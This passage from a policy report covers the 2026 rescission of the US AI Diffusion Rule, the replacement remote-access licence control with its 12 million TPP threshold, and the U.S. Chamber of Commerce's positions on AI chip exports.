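Companies meanwhile struggled to tell which requirements still applied, because BIS had used the rule partly to restate its older guidance. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that its 2023 licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent applied wherever the buyer was. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that an 18-month gap in enforcement might have let Chinese firms buy without licences, but Trump officials disputed that there was a gap.

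Commerce also considered requiring buyers of large numbers of AI chips to invest in American AI infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reported that the department denied this meant a return to the Biden rule. The requirement would have served one of the old rule's aims, more data centres in the United States, through bargaining with buyers instead of caps.

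BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in an interim final rule that also replaced it. The BIS (2026) press release credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for a BIS rule. Morrison Foerster says it came amid global attention to the diversion of advanced chips to China. Some details of the repeal come from *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, in an investment newsletter (Gayed, 2026).

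| Part of the AI Diffusion Rule | Position since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licence requirement for every country | Ended; earlier requirements for certain country groups return, with five countries added |
| Tiers and country caps | Ended |
| Caps for approved data centre operators | Ended |
| Control on model weights | Ended |
| Exception for companies that make or develop chips | Kept |
| Worldwide reach over foreign-made chips that use US technology | Kept |

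The five added countries are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS saw a risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips there without a licence if the exporter reports the transactions. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local rivals in those countries, as the Biden rule would have.

The main new control, on remote access, requires an exporter to get a licence for any destination if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP, about 758 H100s, to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold applies to the combined total across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing a customer's work among them. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

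The replacement rule is closer to the targeted approach business groups had requested. A Greek company no longer needs a licence merely because it has used up a small-order allowance, but it must consider who rents its computers. The new rule does less for the aim Warren and Rounds wanted to protect, because it no longer limits how much of their computing power the big American cloud companies can place abroad. BIS is taking comments on it until 19 January 2027.

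### The Chamber after the rescission

The Chamber did claim some influence over the AI Action Plan. Richards (2025) wrote on 1 August that the final plan reflected many of the core principles in the Chamber's March submission. This claim concerns a broad policy document released two months after the rescission, and it does not amount to taking credit for the end of the rule. In October the Chamber again supported the plan in its response to a White House request about regulations that hinder AI (Richards, 2025).

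The U.S. Chamber of Commerce gave its most specific position on exports on 11 December 2025, in comments on the American AI Exports Program. Under this programme, the government would help groups of companies sell complete packages of American AI technology abroad, from chips to applications. The Chamber wanted the programme to favour reliable partners and keep technology from adversaries, which it said were still trying to evade American export controls.

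The Chamber proposed that officials certify trusted partners based partly on whether they followed export controls and security standards. BIS had used a similar test to choose first-tier countries, but the Chamber's proposal concerned who could join the export groups, not how many chips a country could buy. The Chamber also asked for groups open to foreign partners, few or no requirements for American-made content, and competition among suppliers at every layer of a package.

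Much of the filing concerned obstacles abroad. The Chamber urged Washington to oppose foreign laws that force companies to store data locally, which it saw as a serious threat to cloud services. It also wanted clearer definitions and support for AI that runs on phones, cars and other devices. To help finance exports, it asked the government to renew its overseas investment agency, the US International Development Finance Corporation.
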